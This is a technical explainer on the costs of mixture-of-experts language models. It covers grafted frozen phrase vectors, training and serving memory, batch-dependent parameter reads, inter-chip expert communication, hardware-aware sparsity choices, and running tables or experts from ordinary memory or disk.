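A trained language model has already learned useful vectors for common phrases, so a new model may not have to learn them again. Memory Grafting runs a larger model on the million most frequent phrases of each length from two to four tokens and stores the larger model's vector for the last token of each phrase. These vectors stay frozen while the new model trains. At each position, the new model looks up the longest stored phrase that ends there, and it uses an ordinary Engram table if there is none. A gate like Engram's controls how much of the vector to add.

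Vectors from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's average score to 53.86%, compared with 52.43% for Engram and 51.95% for experts alone. The model with these vectors scored highest of the three on all nine tests. At 0.92 billion parameters, the average rose to 46.98%.

The results depended heavily on which model and layer the vectors came from. Vectors from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, raised the smaller model's average only to 45.83%, compared with 45.62% for the experts-only model. Many of these vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, so they did little to distinguish one phrase from another. Vectors from the middle layers of the Qwen model worked best. Those from deeper layers sometimes raised the loss, perhaps because their information is too abstract for a small model to use easily.

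Computing 3 million vectors took about three hours on one A100 chip. Distillation, the usual way to learn from a larger model, runs that model (the teacher) on every training token. Cheng, Guan and colleagues estimate that for a model with 200 million active parameters and a teacher with 3 billion, this would add about five times the smaller model's training computation. They did not compare the two methods' results.

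Memory Grafting counts only trainable parameters in the budget. The three models it compares have 2.8 billion each, but the frozen vectors add another 12.3 billion stored numbers, more than four times as many. These vectors also contain information from all the text on which the larger model was trained. The comparison therefore shows that frozen vectors are useful when training is the main constraint, but an experts-only model with the same total storage would have about 15 billion parameters and might well do better.

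## Where the cost goes: memory, bandwidth and communication

Inactive parameters add little arithmetic, but a computer still has to store them, read them and often send data between chips to reach them. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model is a useful example because the project published hardware measurements as well as the design. The model uses 23 billion parameters per token, leaving 96% inactive.

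### Memory for training and for use

For a typical training set-up with the Adam optimiser, Wojdyla counts 16 bytes per parameter. The 16-bit parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise 32-bit copy takes 4, and Adam's two running averages take 8. For the whole model, this comes to

535 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 8.56 × 10¹² bytes

or 8.56 TB. A B200, the chip that Marin used, has about 199 GB of fast memory, so the model needs at least 44 chips before there is any room for activations. A dense model with 23 billion parameters would need 368 GB, which fits on two.

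The figure depends on the optimiser. Marin trained most of its matrices with a version of Muon, which normally stores one running average per parameter instead of two. At 12 bytes per parameter, the total would be about 6.4 TB. With either optimiser, an expert that processes 2% of the tokens takes up as much memory as one that processes all of them.

Running the finished model takes much less memory than training it, because only the parameters have to be stored. They take up 1.07 TB at two bytes each, which requires six B200s, or 535 GB at one byte each, which requires three. The 23-billion-parameter dense model fits on one chip at either precision. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 15 chips at one byte per parameter.

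The chips also need room for the attention layers' keys and values, two sets of numbers stored for every earlier token in each text. Given the layer design that Dial lists, a request with 4,096 tokens takes about 0.6 GB in Marin's model at 16-bit precision. Three B200s would have 61 GB left after loading the one-byte parameters, enough for about 100 such requests. Kimi K3 reduces this memory by using linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers keep a state of fixed size for each request, however long the text is, according to LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models.

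### What each step of generation reads

A model generates text one token at a time. At each step it has to read parameters from memory and multiply with them, and the chips can do both at once. For a batch of B requests, the step therefore takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

t ≥ max( 2 × N_a × B / F, (P + B × A) / W )

N_a is the number of active parameters, P is the number of bytes of parameters read, and A is the size in bytes of one request's attention memory. The chips can handle F operations and W bytes per second.

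With a single request, Marin's model reads only the eight selected experts in each layer, along with the attention layers and shared experts. With more requests, each token selects its own eight. If the router picks all 384 experts equally often and independently for each token, one token misses a particular expert with probability 1 − 8/384 = 47/48. The expected number of different experts that the batch uses in a layer is

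384 × (1 − (47/48)^B)

The table below assumes that all the inactive parameters belong to routed experts. These experts then hold about 523 billion parameters in total, and the model reads the other 12 billion at every step.

| Requests in the batch | Experts read per layer | Tokens per expert read | Parameters read per step | Parameters read per token | Same for a dense 23-billion-parameter model |
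|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 23 billion | 23 billion | 23 billion |
| 32 | 188 | 1.4 | 268 billion | 8.4 billion | 0.72 billion |
| 512 | 384 | 10.7 | 535 billion | 1.04 billion | 0.045 billion |

With one request, the inactive parameters add no memory reads. With 32 requests, the model reads half of its experts and uses most of those for only one or two tokens. With 512, it reads nearly all its parameters, 23 times as much as the dense model with the same arithmetic. Uniform routing gives the highest expected number of experts used, and real batches probably use somewhat fewer because some experts are selected more often than others and similar texts tend to select the same ones.

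Much larger batches spread the reading of parameters over more tokens. Giving each expert the 300 or so tokens that keep an H100 busy would take about 14,400 requests for this model. That would reduce the reading to 37 million parameters per token, about 1/620 of the amount for a single request. In a lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the engineer Reiner Pope gives a similar figure, saying that serving users without batching can be a thousand times more expensive.

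Batching doesn't reduce the amount of attention memory read per request, because each request has its own. At 0.6 GB per request, 14,400 requests would need 8.7 TB, about eight times the size of the 16-bit parameters. Reading the attention memory would take longer than reading the experts long before the batch reached that size, so the saving from batching would be far smaller than 620-fold for texts of this length. A large service can still make inactive parameters a minor part of its costs, while a service with a few dozen simultaneous users has to read a large share of them at every step.

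### Sending tokens between chips

Training batches contain millions of tokens, so every expert receives many of them, but no chip can hold the whole model. Marin's team therefore used expert parallelism, which also allowed 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion. Each chip sends its token vectors to the chips that hold the selected experts and gets the results back, instead of gathering every layer's parameters. Engineers call this an all-to-all exchange because any chip may have to send vectors to any other.

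Wojdyla gives an example with 64 chips in one rack and 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 65,536 tokens per chip. The model compresses each vector to 3,072 numbers before sending it to eight experts. In each layer, a chip therefore sends out

65,536 × 8 × 3,072 × 2 bytes = 3.2 GB

and about the same amount comes back. Gathering the layer's 10.9 billion expert parameters would instead bring nearly 22 GB to every chip. At the rack's top speed of 900 GB per second in each direction, the two exchanges take about 7 milliseconds and the gathering about 24. This advantage depends on the batch, because the traffic in vectors grows with the number of tokens and the traffic in parameters doesn't. By the same arithmetic, the two are equal at about 220,000 tokens per chip.

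The exchange works well only over fast links. Between Marin's racks, each chip can send 50 GB per second, one-eighteenth of the speed within a rack, and the same two exchanges would take about 130 milliseconds per layer. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* similarly reports that, on machines with eight chips each, spreading the experts over more chips made training faster within one machine but slower across several. Simpson (2026) writes in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* that bottlenecks between chips were one reason people had considered it unfeasible to train a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared public computers.

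The number of vectors a chip will receive is also not known in advance. In the example, each chip holds six of a layer's 384 experts and receives 3.2 GB on average. If every token in the rack selected all six experts on one chip, that chip would receive 155 GB, more than three-quarters of its memory. Marin's first program avoided reserving that much space by using a fixed capacity, which caused it to drop 3.4% of assignments.

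The alternative is a "ragged" buffer, sized to fit the incoming vectors exactly. *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel* explains that the chips must first exchange the actual vector counts. With large batches, they can do this while other computation is running, so it adds little time. Marin switched to a ragged exchange partway through its run.

Training 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. At a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second per chip, Marin's 768 chips could do this in 17 days. At the 21.5% of peak that the run reached with the fixed buffers, it takes 77 days, close to the 80 the team had planned. Communication accounts for only part of the gap between 17 and 77 days. The chips also process small expert matrices inefficiently, and the 21.5% excludes the work of recomputing activations to save memory.

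Better software can recover some of the lost time. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, wrote new programs for its expert layers that send vectors and compute at the same time. These programs made its training 1.41 times as fast on several racks, with no change to the hardware.

### The best design when hardware time counts

If sparser models run less efficiently, the design with the lowest loss for a given number of operations may not be the best one for a given number of chips and days. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* estimates how much this matters by combining its scaling law with a hardware model. The hardware model uses measured speeds for matrix products and for exchanges between chips to predict how fast a design will train.

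On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse one, although it was the best by operation count alone. Dividing an ordinary feed-forward block into small experts had an even larger effect, with the smallest experts considered taking 2.66 times as long per operation as the largest.

In one example with 32 chips and five days for training, the best design by operation count left 98.5% of its parameters inactive, but the chips could not finish training it in time. A search that accounted for the hardware found a less sparse design with a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest design could reach in the same five days.

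For 256 chips and 20 days, the best design had about 330 billion parameters, 14.5 billion of them active. A design with fewer, larger experts would have let the chips perform 58% more useful operations, but its predicted loss was higher. The best design is therefore a compromise between using operations efficiently and running fast.

The best share of inactive parameters stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3% as the number of chips and days varied, with no clear trend. The large models described earlier are all close to this range. By the same definition, DeepSeek-V3 is at 94.5%, Marin at 95.7% and Kimi K3 at 96.3%.

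The evidence from real training runs is weaker. The researchers trained four of the designs on 64 chips, and the hardware model ranked their speeds correctly. They then compared the two leading designs:

| | Larger experts | Smaller experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 250 billion | 126 billion |
| Active parameters | 8.5 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Inactive share | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Measured efficiency, relative to the fastest of the four | 84% | 69% |

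The model with smaller experts had a lower loss over much of the run when the two were compared at the same number of operations, but the other model overtook it much earlier when they were compared at the same hardware time. The other model was also the sparser of the two. The result is therefore evidence that very small experts take more hardware time per operation, but it doesn't confirm that accounting for hardware time favours less sparsity.

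The hardware model had also predicted 60% relative efficiency for the 250-billion-parameter design, below the measured 84%. If it overestimates the slowdown of sparse models in general, the real optimum is sparser than the calculated one. The paper warns that its software was fairly basic and that the 20-day result extrapolates to about 150 times the computation of the largest run used for the scaling law.

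### Keeping tables in ordinary memory

A computer's ordinary memory is much larger than the fast memory on its AI chips, but the connection between the two is slow. A table can still be kept in ordinary memory if the computer can work out early enough which rows to fetch. Because Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, the computer can start fetching the rows as soon as the model has produced a new token, while the chip runs the first layer. The rows have to arrive before the second layer uses them.

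Cheng and colleagues tested this with a table of 100 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the table takes up 200 GB, two and a half times the memory of the H800 chip that ran the model. Each test processed 512 texts of 100 to 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Tokens per second without the table | With the table in ordinary memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 4 billion parameters | 9,032 | 8,858 | 1.9% |
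| Dense, 8 billion parameters | 6,316 | 6,140 | 2.8% |

The test fetched every row from ordinary memory. A practical system could be faster, because a few phrases account for most lookups and the chip could keep their rows in its own memory. The rows for very rare phrases could go on a solid-state drive (SSD). But the test used dense models to keep the traffic between experts out of the measurement. In a model with experts spread over many chips, this traffic might compete with the lookups.

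The saving also applies only after training. During training, Engram's tables are spread across the memory of the AI chips, which exchange rows and gradients with one another. At 16 bytes per parameter, a table of 100 billion parameters would take 1.6 TB.

### Running experts from a disk

Experts are harder to fetch in advance. A router chooses experts from the hidden state, which is not available until the earlier layers have run, so the choice is known only just before the experts are used. In Marin's model, the eight experts selected in each of the 48 layers hold 10.9 billion parameters in total. Even at half a byte per parameter, an SSD that delivers 5 GB per second would take more than a second to load them for one token.

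Programs can avoid most of this reading by keeping frequently used experts in faster memory. InsiderLLM's *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up* (2026) measured a 177-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 32 GB of RAM. The model generated 8.7 tokens per second and read only about 25 MB from the SSD per token. With the standard settings, the program put just 5.4 GB of the model on a 24 GB graphics card, and a cheaper card was equally fast. Filling the 24 GB card's memory made generation 34% to 40% faster.

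*180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM* (Ziadé, November 2026) described a simpler method that streams experts directly from the SSD. The method came within 6% of the generation speed of Strata, a specialised program that keeps the most used experts on the graphics card and others in ordinary memory.

These examples serve one person at a time, which is the best case for storing experts on disk. With 32 requests and uniform routing, a model like Marin's would use about half of its experts at every step, so a small cache of popular experts would no longer help much. Embedding tables don't have this problem. If each lookup reads 1,280 16-bit numbers, as in Engram-27B, 32 requests need only 82 KB per table layer, regardless of the table's size.

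### Experts and dense models in the same memory

Comparisons at equal computation favour mixture-of-experts models because they leave out memory use. If two models take up the same memory and train on the same text, the one that uses more of its parameters on each token should do better. The formula in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* gives a reduction in loss of about 1.2% for each doubling of the number of experts used per token. When Jelassi and colleagues compared models with equal total parameters, dense models also did better at reasoning and mathematics, though not at factual recall.

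A dense model with 535 billion parameters would have this advantage, but it would do 23 times as much arithmetic per token as Marin's model. With the same training compute, it could process only about 770 billion tokens instead of 18 trillion. That is 1.4 tokens per parameter, which would leave it severely undertrained.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* summarises a 2025 study of scaling laws in which Ludziejewski and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models can be more memory-efficient than dense ones. They also found that adding experts keeps lowering the loss at constant computation per token, so available memory limits how many experts are practical.

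After training, a mixture-of-experts model's speed advantage over a dense model that uses the same memory is largest when serving a single user. For one request, a dense 535-billion-parameter model has to read all its parameters for each token, 23 times as many as Marin's model. In a batch of 512, both models read all their parameters, and the dense model is slower only because it does more arithmetic. On eight H100s with one byte per parameter, reading takes at least 20 milliseconds per step for either model, while the dense model's arithmetic takes at least 69. These figures exclude attention. Home users with a fixed amount of memory are typically single users in this sense. InsiderLLM had advised its readers to run dense models since February 2026, but reversed that advice in September after its own measurements contradicted it.
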